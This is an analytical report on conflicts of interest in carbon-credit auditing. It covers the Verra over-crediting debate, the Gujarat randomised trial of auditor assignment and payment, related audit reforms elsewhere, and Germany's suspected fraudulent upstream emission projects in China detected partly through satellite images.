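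### Why 64% is not an error rate

Verra objected that the researchers had picked 95 projects they already knew to be over-credited, out of the 2,485 it had registered. The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, a trade association, called this selective sampling. Giles and Coglianese answered that their report says the sample isn't representative. They had only wanted to see whether a few auditing firms or many had approved the over-credited projects.

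For that purpose the sample is reasonable, but it contains no information about how often auditors get things wrong. A firm that does enough audits will eventually approve a bad project even if it is nearly always right. Suppose every firm makes serious mistakes at the same rate, and that each mistake is independent of the others. The chance that a firm has made at least one is then:

1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of audits)

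Three very different markets give almost the same answer:

| Audits per firm | Error rate | Firms with at least one serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |

Real audits aren't independent like this, because the same projects come up for audit repeatedly. But a share of around 64% is compatible with a wide range of error rates.

Verra pointed out that the 95 projects were less than 4% of those it had validated, but nobody had shown that the other 2,390 were sound. Most of the Verra projects in the forest evaluations had claimed significantly larger emissions reductions than the evidence supported.

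Verra also says that just four firms carried out most of the validations of the 95 projects. This is compatible with the count of 21, since a single audit is enough to put a firm in that count. The four firms might have been unusually careless, but they could also have validated most of the 95 simply because they do most of the audits in the three sectors. Verra's reply doesn't give their share of those audits, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

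A fair comparison would need to show how many projects of each type each firm audited, and how many of those later proved over-credited. Verra's *VVB Performance Monitoring Program* now lists, for each firm and methodology, how many requests Verra closed in 2025, how many it returned, what percentage it approved and how many problems its reviewers raised on average. These figures measure how well an audit satisfied Verra's reviewers, not whether the credits were real. The tables that rate firms by project category also omit firms that fell below Verra's benchmark.

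### Why a paid auditor leans towards the client

The main argument draws on research into other kinds of auditing, with the count of 21 firms as a supporting check. It starts from the fact that a developer picks an auditor from the registry's approved list, negotiates a fee and pays it. Verra accepts this description but sees nothing wrong with the arrangement, because companies also pay for their own financial audits, food safety inspections and environmental certificates. It asks, "Who else would?" The registry could. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that the registry Isometric selects and pays the auditors itself and gets its own income from credit buyers.

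Auditors also depend on repeat business. Developers earn more when they receive more credits, and they can take their next project to a different firm. Giles argues that an auditor who rejected most of a project's credits would struggle to find work again, and that everyone in the market understands this without saying it. She infers this from the incentives and, in the interview, gives no example of a strict firm that lost its clients. The registry, which could demand stricter audits, also earns more when it issues more credits. Ostfeld reports that issuance fees brought Verra $23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of its revenue.

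Even an auditor who ignores the money may favour the client. Self-serving bias is the tendency to interpret evidence in line with one's own interests, usually without noticing. Giles describes a laboratory experiment in which auditors imagined working for the seller in an invented deal. They viewed the seller's position more favourably than people without that role, although nothing was at stake. Other experimenters tried to weaken the bias by making financial auditors explain their reasoning to a small panel, but the auditors became more biased.

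This matters more in carbon audits than in many others because the evidence often permits several answers. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. In a market for pollution permits, an inspector can compare a factory's claim with a continuous reading from its chimney, but a carbon auditor has no such reading for the trees that somebody would have felled without the project.

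Giles and Coglianese argue that impartiality rules leave the main conflict of interest in place, which is that developers hire and pay their auditors. The rules mostly address ties an auditor could avoid, such as advising a project it later audits. For example, the UN's new crediting mechanism under the Paris Agreement requires auditors to analyse threats to their own impartiality, and names consultancy and project finance among them. When Drilled asked the UN body in charge about payment by developers, it described its accreditation checks and regular surveillance, neither of which changes who hires the auditor.

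Giles and Coglianese draw the fairly modest conclusion that audits cannot guarantee that credits are real, and the trade association nearly concedes this in its reply. According to their rejoinder, the association acknowledged "subjective bias" in auditors' work and said the practical problems of fixing it were unresolved. Audits may still prevent a good deal of over-crediting, since an auditor who accepts a doubtful assumption may well reject an invented one. The laboratory studies and the 95 projects don't show how many extra credits the bias produces. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, is better evidence that payment itself affects what auditors report.

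### Bad rules and missed breaches

In its reply, Verra attributes the cookstove cases to alleged fraud by the former head of the developer, C-Quest Capital, and the forest cases mainly to old methodologies that it has since replaced. The rice projects are the only ones for which it accepts that auditors performed badly. Giles and Coglianese responded that the cause "isn't the point", because the credits were undeserved and many auditors approved them anyway.

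That answer is evidence against the claim that audits guarantee quality. It is weaker evidence of bias, because a completely impartial auditor who correctly applied a generous rule would also have approved the project and been counted among the 21 firms. The remedy also depends on the cause. Only a better rule will help if an auditor correctly applies a bad one, but better evidence, more time or a stronger reason to look might help if an auditor misses a breach of a good rule.

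Kariba, a forest project in Zimbabwe, was over-credited largely because of a bad rule. Ostfeld recounts that its developer, South Pole, at first expected about 52 million credits. After it applied VM0009, the methodology that set no limit on how far the reference area could differ from the project, the estimate rose to nearly 200 million. Four auditors approved the project. South Pole later learned of major problems, but Verra's rules did not require a new baseline for ten years. Verra announced in September 2025 that it was cancelling excess credits and seeking compensation for 15 million of them. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist, told Drilled that when methodologies are this weak, verification is "window dressing", however well the auditor does the job.

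The rice projects broke a clear rule. Verra allowed the UN methodology they used only for projects with annual emission reductions below a set threshold. Developers in China split large operations into dozens of nearly identical projects, each just under the limit. Many were written by the same consultancy, covered neighbouring or overlapping fields and won approval on the same day. Some claimed credit for irrigation methods that were already common in China, and others had no credible evidence that farmers had changed anything. Farmers told investigators that they had never heard of the projects. Verra rejected 37 of the projects and, for the first time, imposed significant sanctions on the auditors.

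Each file might have looked acceptable on its own, because its claimed reductions were below the limit. Someone comparing all 37 files could have seen the splitting much more easily from their authors, dates and coordinates.

REDD-Monitor's *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China* describes projects whose auditors could not confirm that the authorities had given the approvals Verra's rules require, or that the developer's documents were authentic. Reading the developer's copy of a permit more closely may not help establish whether it is genuine, so an auditor has to ask the office that supposedly issued it.

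It is sometimes unclear whether the rule or the auditor failed. A project in India claimed to have handed out 700,000 to 800,000 LED bulbs, but Drilled found that its documents listed only about 20 interviews with users. The documents gave each user's location only as a state, and the file meant to show the project's location contained a map of India. An auditor should arguably have rejected these documents, but the methodology may not have required addresses, in which case the auditor had no breach to report.

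The forest baselines raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Verra told developers to make conservative choices where an estimate was uncertain, but in a study that Ostfeld quotes, Haya and colleagues found that developers often did the opposite. The researchers attributed the worst over-crediting to poor implementation by developers and poor verification by auditors, not to the written requirements. Verra's instruction to be conservative gave the auditor of Project 1112 in Brazil grounds to question its official baseline, since one permitted algorithm produced a figure only a tenth as high.

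In practice this would have been difficult. The rule set no threshold for what counted as conservative, and the auditor would have had to calculate the alternative, then tell a paying client to accept the lower figure. Confirming that the developer had followed each step was far easier. Carbon Market Watch's *Error log* (2023) criticizes Verra's rules for leaving auditors free to treat the assessment as a "tick the box exercise". If self-serving bias does affect the number of credits, it would probably have the most effect under a vague rule like this.

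A working group convened by the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), the oversight body that labels methodologies, also considers the distinction essential. ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) sets out the group's views but does not present them as the ICVCM's own. The group wants penalties for serious errors only when the auditor, not the methodology, caused them. It suggests that registries record each case in which an auditor endorses many more credits than the registry's own reviewers then accept. This record would help identify careless auditors but would miss any error that the reviewers also overlooked.

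### A small market with too few auditors

Few firms do this work. An internal ICVCM review in 2025 found about 80 approved auditors across 14 crediting programmes, and only 11 of them were approved by five or more programmes. Under the UN's older Clean Development Mechanism, ten auditors carried out about 99% of verifications in the most recent reporting period, and only 8 of the 28 accredited auditors could cover every sector. Qualified local staff are especially scarce in regions such as sub-Saharan Africa, where demand is growing faster than expertise, so audits there take longer.

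An auditor with more work than it can handle should be able to afford to lose a client, so the shortage should weaken the incentive to be lenient for the sake of repeat business. But overstretched staff have less time to look for problems. The working group also worries about firms that underprice and understaff their audits. It proposes that registries publish a rough range for the number of days an audit should take, which suggests that firms still compete on price despite the shortage.

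A developer who dislikes an auditor's findings may be able to hire another auditor. The working group calls this "opinion shopping" and wants registries to forbid developers from changing auditors while findings remain open. It also wants a shared database of rejected and cancelled projects and negative opinions, so that a project can't return under a different name. The group gives no figures on how often developers switch for this reason. Its concern is still somewhat credible because its members included Verra, the trade association and several auditing firms, which had little to gain from exaggerating the problem. The group did not recommend that developers stop paying auditors, and it noted that changing who pays would not remove every conflict of interest.

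Greater transparency could also help developers shop for a lenient auditor. Verra says it published its data on auditors' performance partly to help developers choose an auditor, and a developer can now see which firms' audits pass with the fewest objections. This will favour thorough firms if Verra's reviewers are strict, but if the reviewers tend to overlook generous assumptions, it will favour firms that also overlook them.

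### When the auditor buys the software

Participants in the ICVCM working group expect AI to help with desk reviews and structured checks, leaving auditors more time for site visits and analysis. They left a later group to decide how to oversee such tools. If auditors buy the tools themselves, most of the incentives described above will also apply to the software.

Suppose a firm buys a tool that compares a project's monitoring report with satellite images and other records. The firm decides which documents to upload and how large a discrepancy must be for the tool to flag it. At a threshold of 5% the tool might flag forty discrepancies, and at 20% only six. Either threshold could be defensible. But each flagged discrepancy takes up staff time, probably for a fixed fee, and annoys the client who pays that fee. So the auditor has a reason to choose 20%, and self-serving bias would make that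 choice feel like good professional judgement. Vendors would also have a reason to make 20% the default, since auditors are their customers.

Software would apply the same standard to every client, whereas a person may be more lenient with some than with others. But a lenient setting would affect every audit. If the ten largest firms all bought the same tool, that leniency would spread through most of the market, and a second audit by another firm would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

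Whether the registry can see the tool's full output also matters. If it receives every discrepancy, along with the auditor's reason for dismissing it, its staff can question dismissals that look too convenient. They can't do this if the auditor can delete discrepancies before submitting the report. Some checks are also impossible for a tool that has only one auditor's files. To find the split rice projects, software would have needed the files of neighbouring projects, including those audited by other firms. The registry holds all of these files.

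## The Gujarat experiment: changing who pays the auditor

In 2009, four economists and the pollution regulator of Gujarat, in western India, began a randomised trial in which some factories could no longer choose or pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the change cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and that the factories then polluted less. The audits covered smoke and waste water, but Gujarat's auditors, like carbon auditors, were normally chosen and paid by the companies they audited. The researchers could also check the auditors' reports against a second measurement.

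### The old system

Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. Each plant hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and take air and water samples. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing an inaccurate report. A plant that filed no audit could have its water and electricity cut off.

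Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000. Auditors were paid so little that many were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator gave the reports only a cursory review because it thought them useless for enforcement. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished on the grounds that the regulator wasn't following them up, but lost.

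### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for the new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the average cost and a small profit.
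3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

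The accuracy score started with this calculation for each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts all pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the errors separately for six water measures and three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages.

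Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the regulator, so these visits show how auditors reported when they expected no check.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The readings from plants under the old system fell into these ranges:

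| Particulate reading | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% of the limit | 20% | 22% |
| 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were inventing readings that would pass without attracting attention. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-checks showed no such cluster. If plants had spent only as much on filters as they needed to pass, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

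Software could find this pattern from the reports alone, which would be a good reason to distrust the audits as a group. But it could not rule out innocent explanations, because doing so took a second set of measurements. Nor could it tell which reports were false, because 19% of the back-check readings were also in the suspicious range. Some invented figures may even have made clean plants look dirtier, since writing down a narrow pass cost less than measuring a very low reading. Auditors who knew about the software could also avoid detection by spreading their invented readings more naturally.

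A pattern in pollution readings is more useful for deciding where to send an inspector than as proof. A pattern in project files can sometimes be closer to proof. For example, the matching authors and dates of the split rice projects in China were strong evidence of what the developers had done.

The same four researchers found evidence for targeting visits in a related experiment. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling inspections at some Gujarat plants, with the extra visits assigned at random, raised compliance only slightly. Using a model, the researchers estimate that inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most. The experiment studied inspections of plants, not auditors, but it suggests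 that even imperfect leads are valuable. Some back-checks still need to be random, because checking only suspicious cases would not reveal how often auditors are wrong overall.

### What happened under the new system

Auditors reported much more accurately under the new system, although the false reports did not disappear.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported compliance minus back-checked compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
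| Average auditor's reading minus back-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75% to 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. Better firms joining the new system therefore can't explain the result. The firms evidently knew how to report high readings and did so when their incentives changed.

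About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. The estimate drops to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers found good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

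The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times. More accurate carbon audits would similarly make a difference only if the registry refused credits when an auditor reported a problem.

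### Which part of the package worked

The trial cannot show what central payment would achieve alone, because the researchers had too few plants to test each change separately. The experimental result is the combined effect of all the changes.

There is weaker evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Reported pollution at plants in the old system did not jump. The bonus probably helped, provided nothing else changed for only one group at that time. It cannot explain the whole difference between the two systems, because reported readings were already higher under the new system before the bonus began. There are also tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at plants in the old system after learning that back-checks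 could happen there too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Auditors could pocket a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked them. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor would still have a reason to invent readings if the fee didn't cover laboratory costs. This reasoning is plausible, but the trial did not test any of these combinations.

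### Evidence from other audits

Italy provides a better test of how auditors are assigned. From late 2012, it replaced auditors chosen by mayors with auditors drawn at random as each auditor's term ended, without changing national rules on pay. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that had switched with others still waiting. The switch raised budget surpluses by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax.

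Municipal auditors are closer to carbon auditors than someone measuring smoke is, in that they advise on budgets and use more judgement. But the study measured municipal finances, not the accuracy of audits. The reform also ended reappointments and brought in many new auditors, and in small municipalities these newcomers accounted for most of the improvement. The reform was politically fragile too, and in 2019 large municipalities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

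Replacing the individual auditor while the client still chooses the firm seems to do less. In the United States, the partner in charge of a public company's audit must periodically be replaced. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found no evidence that audit quality declined the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner improved it. The data covered 2,385 rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication. Gujarat's old system went further and required plants to change audit firms after three years, but auditors still filed false reports.

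The evidence from South Korea is contradictory. Listed companies there choose their own auditor for six years, then the regulator appoints one for the next three. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator appointed the auditor, but rose at companies that had kept the same auditor for at least six years. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that the system was associated with better financial reports. They judged quality mainly by how much companies smoothed their profits from year to year, a much less direct test than repeating a measurement.

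Korean companies also have to pay the appointed auditor, which gives that auditor bargaining power. Average audit fees rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*. New standards for audit hours contributed to the increase. Gujarat's fixed fee prevented auditors from charging more to plants that could not refuse them.

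Beijing's pilot carbon market made the opposite change to Gujarat's. The city had assigned and paid the firms that verified companies' emissions, but from the 2015 compliance year, the companies had to pay them. The city also hired experts to score every report and paid for second visits to about a third of the companies. Those visits found no evidence of manipulation. Publicly funded back-checks may therefore protect accuracy even when companies pay their verifiers, although this evidence covers only one year in one city. S&P Global (2022) reported that China's environment ministry had found negligence and fraud by four firms assessing power companies' emissions data for the national carbon market.

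The trial led Gujarat's regulator to require random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment, and it expects the auditing system to support carbon trading. The rules leave fees and the method of payment to later guidelines. Industries can also hire the auditors to check their own compliance, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), so it is unclear how much of Gujarat's separation between auditor and client will survive.

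### Which carbon measurements can be repeated

A back-check needs something that a second person can measure. Pollution in Gujarat varied from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but differences caused by that variation should average out over many readings. Only some of the quantities in a carbon claim can be checked this way.

| Quantity | Can someone measure it again? |
|---|---|
| Forest cleared inside a project | Yes, even years later if good satellite images exist |
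| Electricity from a wind farm | Yes, by testing the meter and comparing its records with the grid's |
| Stoves present and in use | Yes, if the visit takes place soon after the audit |
| Tree sizes in a sample plot | Yes, but converting size to carbon requires a further estimate |
| Firewood burned before a stove project | Not unless someone metered it at the time; otherwise, households can only recall it |
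| Clearing displaced by a project (leakage) | The clearing can be measured again, but not its cause |
| Forest loss or wind-farm construction without the project | No |

The forest project discussed earlier earned 7.5 times too many credits because of its baseline. A back-check would confirm the forest loss that the auditor reported, so the auditor's error under Gujarat's formula would be zero. The auditor would earn the highest fee, and the project would keep its excess credits.

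A second auditor who recalculated the baseline using the same rule would get the same figure. If the rule left room for choice, as it did for Project 1112 in Brazil, the two auditors might disagree without either breaking the rule. The registry could instead compare the auditor's figure with an independent evaluation, but evaluators also disagree about individual projects, so an honest auditor's bonus could depend on which team the registry hired.

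Registries could make the calculation repeatable by specifying the comparison forests, the data and the formula in advance. A back-check would then catch an auditor who had accepted a calculation that didn't follow the formula, but it would not show whether the formula itself was too generous.

Random assignment and central payment could help even where back-checks are impossible, because they give auditors less reason to accept a developer's most favourable assumption when the methodology leaves room for judgement. However, an accuracy bonus for matching a back-checker's stove count could lead auditors to focus on counting stoves and examine the baseline less closely.

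## Germany's fake oil-field projects in China: what satellite images revealed

Archived satellite images let anyone check, years later, whether a plant stood at a certain place on a certain date. In Germany, this check helped uncover climate projects at Chinese oil fields that auditors had approved as new, although the plants were already there. The German Environment Agency (UBA) had approved 66 projects in China, and by late 2024 it considered 45 of them suspect. Its president nevertheless concluded that studying images from a desk was often not enough. Developers gave up about three quarters of the credits that the agency blocked in August 2024, but only after it threatened to inspect their sites.

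### A fuel quota that companies could partly meet abroad

Companies that sell petrol and diesel in Germany must cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their fuel by a set percentage, for example by blending in biofuel. From 2020 they could also use certificates for upstream emission reductions (UER), which are cuts made before the crude oil reaches a refinery. Oil wells bring up gas as well as oil, and operators often burn the gas in a flare where collecting it doesn't pay. A project that collected the gas instead could earn certificates. Fuel suppliers could use certificates for up to 1.2 percentage points of their required cut, according to *Projects in the fuel sector (UERV)*, a guide from Germany's emissions trading authority, DEHSt.

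The procedure resembled a carbon registry's, with the agency in Verra's role. An auditor validated the project's design, and the agency decided on the application within two months. The project could then earn certificates for at most one year. After another audit confirmed the reductions, the agency had four weeks to release the certificates. It also had to review the audit report more fully within a year of the end of the crediting period, using documents and, "if necessary", a visit.

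Developers had to apply before their projects started, a rule that partly tested for additionality. If a plant was already collecting gas in 2019, certificates that became available in 2020 were probably not the reason for building it. The rule could not exclude a new plant that the oil company would have built anyway. But it let people settle part of the additionality question by checking a date instead of estimating a counterfactual that nobody could observe.

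### From an anonymous tip to police searches

The rules required auditors to visit each site. Informants later doubted that auditors could have done so during the early Covid-19 lockdowns, according to *Sogenannte Upstream Emission Reduction-Zertifikate* (2024), written government answers published by the Bundestag, the German parliament.

According to the same answers, the agency received an anonymous tip about a single project in late August 2023. It examined the file and satellite images, established that work had begun too early, and deleted the certificates. In October, a market participant alleged irregularities at several other projects, but gave details only in mid-December. By February 2024, informants had made more specific allegations, questioning whether some projects existed and whether their coordinates, permits and monitoring reports were genuine.

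Insiders in the Chinese carbon market also wrote to the agency, accusing auditors of having "colluded with Beijing Karbon", a carbon consultancy, according to DW's *How a Chinese firm ran a billion-euro carbon credit scam* (2024). In the joint investigation behind the article, reporters from the broadcasters DW and ZDF identified at least 16 projects that were in all likelihood fraudulent, almost all of which seemed to have close links to Beijing Karbon. The consultancy did not reply to their questions.

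By mid-2024, ZDF had examined 12 projects. The lawyer Wolfgang Heinze told a parliamentary committee that ZDF's research had confirmed or strengthened the suspicion of fraud in every one (Heinze (2024), in *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung am 04.12.2024 zum Antrag gemäß BT-Drs. 20/13223*). At five more projects, the companies that actually ran the plants contacted the German authorities and said they had never known that anyone had registered the projects.

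The government decided in May 2024 to close the scheme to new projects. In July, police searched company premises in Kerpen, Cologne and Langenbach, as Table.Media's *CO2 certificates* (2024) reported. Prosecutors were targeting three auditing firms, Verico SCE, Müller-BBM Cert and TÜV Rheinland, and investigating 17 of their managers and employees on suspicion of joint commercial fraud. In September, the agency announced that eight projects would not receive the certificates they had applied for, which covered about 215,000 tonnes.

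None of this amounts to a conviction. Verico told DW it had no reason to doubt its auditors' work, Müller-BBM Cert said it was sure its employees had committed no offence, and TÜV Rheinland said it was still investigating. The 45 projects are those under suspicion. In November 2024, the agency was reversing its approval of about a third of them and had opened three proceedings that could lead to the suspension of individual auditors. Berlin's prosecutors were still investigating in January 2025, according to a parliamentary question in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Kontrollmechanismen bei internationalen Klimaschutzprojekten sowie beim Import von Biokraftstoffen* (2025). The criminal cases and the revocations may have progressed considerably since those dates.

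Prosecutors put the damage at €1.125 billion, according to press reports that opposition members cited in parliament. The government replied that multiplying the number of suspected certificates by their market price would not give the actual loss, because the agency had not yet issued many of them or could still reclaim them.

### What an image can prove

Verbio, a German biofuel producer, bought the rights to certificates from a project in Xinjiang that was supposed to save more than 120,000 tonnes by collecting gas at an oil field. The project documents said construction had started in September 2020. DW obtained a satellite image from March 2019, eighteen months earlier, that already showed the large gas tanks the reports described as new. It also showed truck tracks at the loading point and a safety flare, so the plant was apparently already in use.

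A satellite image of finished tanks is strong evidence because it sets a latest possible date for their construction, while an image of an empty site sets an earliest one. If a developer applies for approval in June 2021, and the archive shows no tanks in January but tanks in October, the developer may or may not have broken the rule against building before applying. An image of finished tanks in May would prove a breach, while one of an empty site in July would largely clear the developer. More frequent images narrow the range of possible construction dates.

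Images can also expose errors in equipment lists. At one plant, the certified documents listed six large gas tanks, but photographs and satellite images showed only four, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site. The inspection reports recorded seven visits by the auditor's staff. Axel Michaelowa, a specialist in carbon markets at the University of Zurich, thought it unlikely that the inspectors had ever been there. The mismatch shows that the certified description was wrong, but it doesn't prove that the inspectors never visited, since a careless inspector could have copied the number from the developer's plans.

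The German Environment Agency had similar evidence for one of the eight projects it stopped in 2024. Satellite images and technical analysis showed that work had started too early, and the agency refused certificates for 55,225 tonnes, according to its *UBA refuses to approve certificates for eight UER projects*.

This kind of check suits automation unusually well. It needs the coordinates, the claimed start date, a list of large equipment and an archive of dated images, but no forecast or judgment about which assumptions are conservative. The images also come from outside the project, unlike the documentation, which "looked wonderful" to Verbio's Stefan Schreiber. Software could compare the images with each project's claims on the day the application arrived and pass doubtful cases to a person.

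In the German case, journalists and officials compared the images themselves. Their results show that the evidence existed, but give no error rate for a program doing the same work. A program might miss a small compressor, or mistake an old tank for a new one when a developer has added equipment to an existing site. The reporters avoided the second problem in the Xinjiang case because they could match the tanks in the old picture to the ones in the reports.

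Comparing the project files would have raised suspicion even without satellite images. Fakti reports that at least one of the two busiest auditing firms, Müller-BBM Cert and Verico, had worked on 48 of the 66 Chinese projects. Michaelowa told DW that this concentration, together with the links to one consultancy, "should have immediately set off alarm bells". A simple database query would have found the concentration of auditors, although a small, specialised market might have few auditors for innocent reasons. The links to the consultancy, Beijing Karbon, were harder to see because different companies had submitted the projects.

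### What the agency's president concluded

Dirk Messner, the agency's president, said when he announced the eight decisions that simply assessing projects remotely from satellite images, or reviewing developers' reports, was "often not sufficient to uncover and prove misuse of the UER system".

His conclusion covers paper review as well as images, and it concerns both discovering an abuse and proving it. The same announcement does credit images with exposing the project that started early. The government later made a narrower claim in another set of written answers, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Mutmaßlicher Betrug bei Fake-Klimaprojekten in China* (2024). It said that checking satellite data on screen is not always enough to prove that a project is unlawful, and that investigators may also need technical tests, site visits and research into who is behind the project.

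Heinze sorts the reported irregularities into four groups. Images would help much more with some of these than with others.

| Irregularity | What an image could show | What would need other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No project, or none at the stated coordinates | Whether a plant stands there | Whether the developer gave a false location or made a mistake |
| Work began before approval | Equipment older than the application | Whether old equipment was later replaced or extended |
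| Ineligible gas, such as gas from a gas field instead of an oil field | Perhaps the type of site | Where the gas came from and how much the plant collected |
| Faulty documents | Some contradictions, such as a wrong number of tanks | Whether permits, contracts and meter readings are genuine |

The five operators who had never heard of their registration illustrate this limit. Their plants existed, so a picture would have seemed to support the application, but somebody else had claimed the reductions. To discover this, an investigator had to speak to the operator or examine ownership records and contracts. The agency also found unclear project structures, developers with too little control over their own projects, and implausible technical data.

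A satellite image that shows a plant before its supposed construction date proves that the approved start date was false, but it can't show what the auditor knew. The auditor may have colluded with the developer, been deceived by the developer or been careless, and a criminal court would have to determine which.

### Why seven developers withdrew

In the other seven cases, new, more detailed satellite images raised doubts about when the projects had started. The agency confronted the developers and said it would inspect the sites. The developers did not make the visits possible and withdrew their applications, which covered 159,574 tonnes.

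The images therefore gave the agency grounds to ask for a visit, and developers withdrew their applications rather than face one. A developer can answer a question about an image with another document, or argue that the tanks belong to somebody else. That is harder in front of an inspector who can read the date on a tank's nameplate, look at the meter and ask the workers how long the plant has been running. By withdrawing, a developer could avoid giving the agency evidence that might also interest the prosecutors.

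An honest developer would have lost much or all of its income from the scheme by withdrawing an application, because a project could earn certificates for only one year. This makes the withdrawals suspicious, but there are possible innocent explanations. A developer might have a genuine contract with an oil company that refused to admit foreign investigators, or China's government could block an official mission. Messner called the refusals "a very strong indication" that developers were unwilling to meet their obligations or lacked the control over their projects that the rules required. Either failing would justify withholding certificates without proving that the plant saved no gas.

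S&P Global's *Germany suspends UER certificates from eight Chinese projects* (2024) goes further than the evidence by attributing to the agency the statement that the eight projects had not achieved the promised reduction of 215,000 tonnes. In its announcement, the agency said that it had prevented unauthorised certificates from reaching the market. It had established that one project started early, but withdrawals at the other seven meant it did not have to prove anything about them before the 31 August deadline.

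The threat of inspection also depended on developers' cooperation. The agency asked to visit 21 projects, including these eight, but developers gave unrestricted permission for only five. By early September 2024, investigators had visited two of the five. Because a German authority has no official powers in China, the agency had hired the international law firm Dentons, whose Chinese partner firm could reach remote sites. Inspections would have deterred fraud better if developers had needed to secure access for inspectors before receiving approval. Software could help choose which sites to visit, much as even imperfect leads made inspections in Gujarat more effective, but it could not give inspectors access to them.

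### Why nobody looked earlier

The March 2019 image predates the scheme's first certificate. Steffen Bilger and Anja Weisgerber, members of parliament for the opposition Christian Democrats, criticised the government for not using such images sooner (Bilger and Weisgerber (2024), in *Politisches Versagen von Bundesumweltministerin Lemke bei der Aufklärung möglicher Betrugsfälle bei Kraftstoff-Zertifikaten*). By their account, the government had told them that the agency checked satellite images only after the first suspicions arose, because it was not required to examine them, and that site visits were not part of the routine procedure.

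The law relied mainly on auditors to check that the developer's information was correct and complete, and required them to visit the site before approval. An auditor who visited the Xinjiang site should have found finished gas tanks where the application described a future project. But the developer hired the auditor, which created a conflict of interest.

*Rechtsfolgen unrichtiger Upstream-Emissionsminderungsnachweise* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), a paper by parliament's research service, explains that the agency made only a summary check of the audit report before releasing certificates. A fuller review followed within the next year. Bilger and Weisgerber are right that the rules allowed a site visit during this review, but the agency could not insist on entering a site in China. Messner told DW that three employees dealt with the projects and lacked the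 capacity to review them all.

Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, might have noticed that the audits were poor, but it was not monitoring this work either. Heinze reports that DAkkS told ZDF this was because upstream projects had never been part of the auditors' accreditation. The rules treated auditors as qualified if they held a general accreditation for greenhouse gas audits. The agency relied on the auditors' reports, and nobody routinely checked how the auditors produced them.

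An image check would have been most useful during the two months the agency took to decide on an application, because certificates became hard to recover once developers had sold them. By November 2024, the agency had released certificates for 6.88 million tonnes, and fuel suppliers had used 6.60 million of these towards their quotas. These totals include certificates from projects that nobody suspects. For the 45 suspected projects, the government counted certificates for about 3.9 million tonnes that the agency could still reclaim or had not yet issued.

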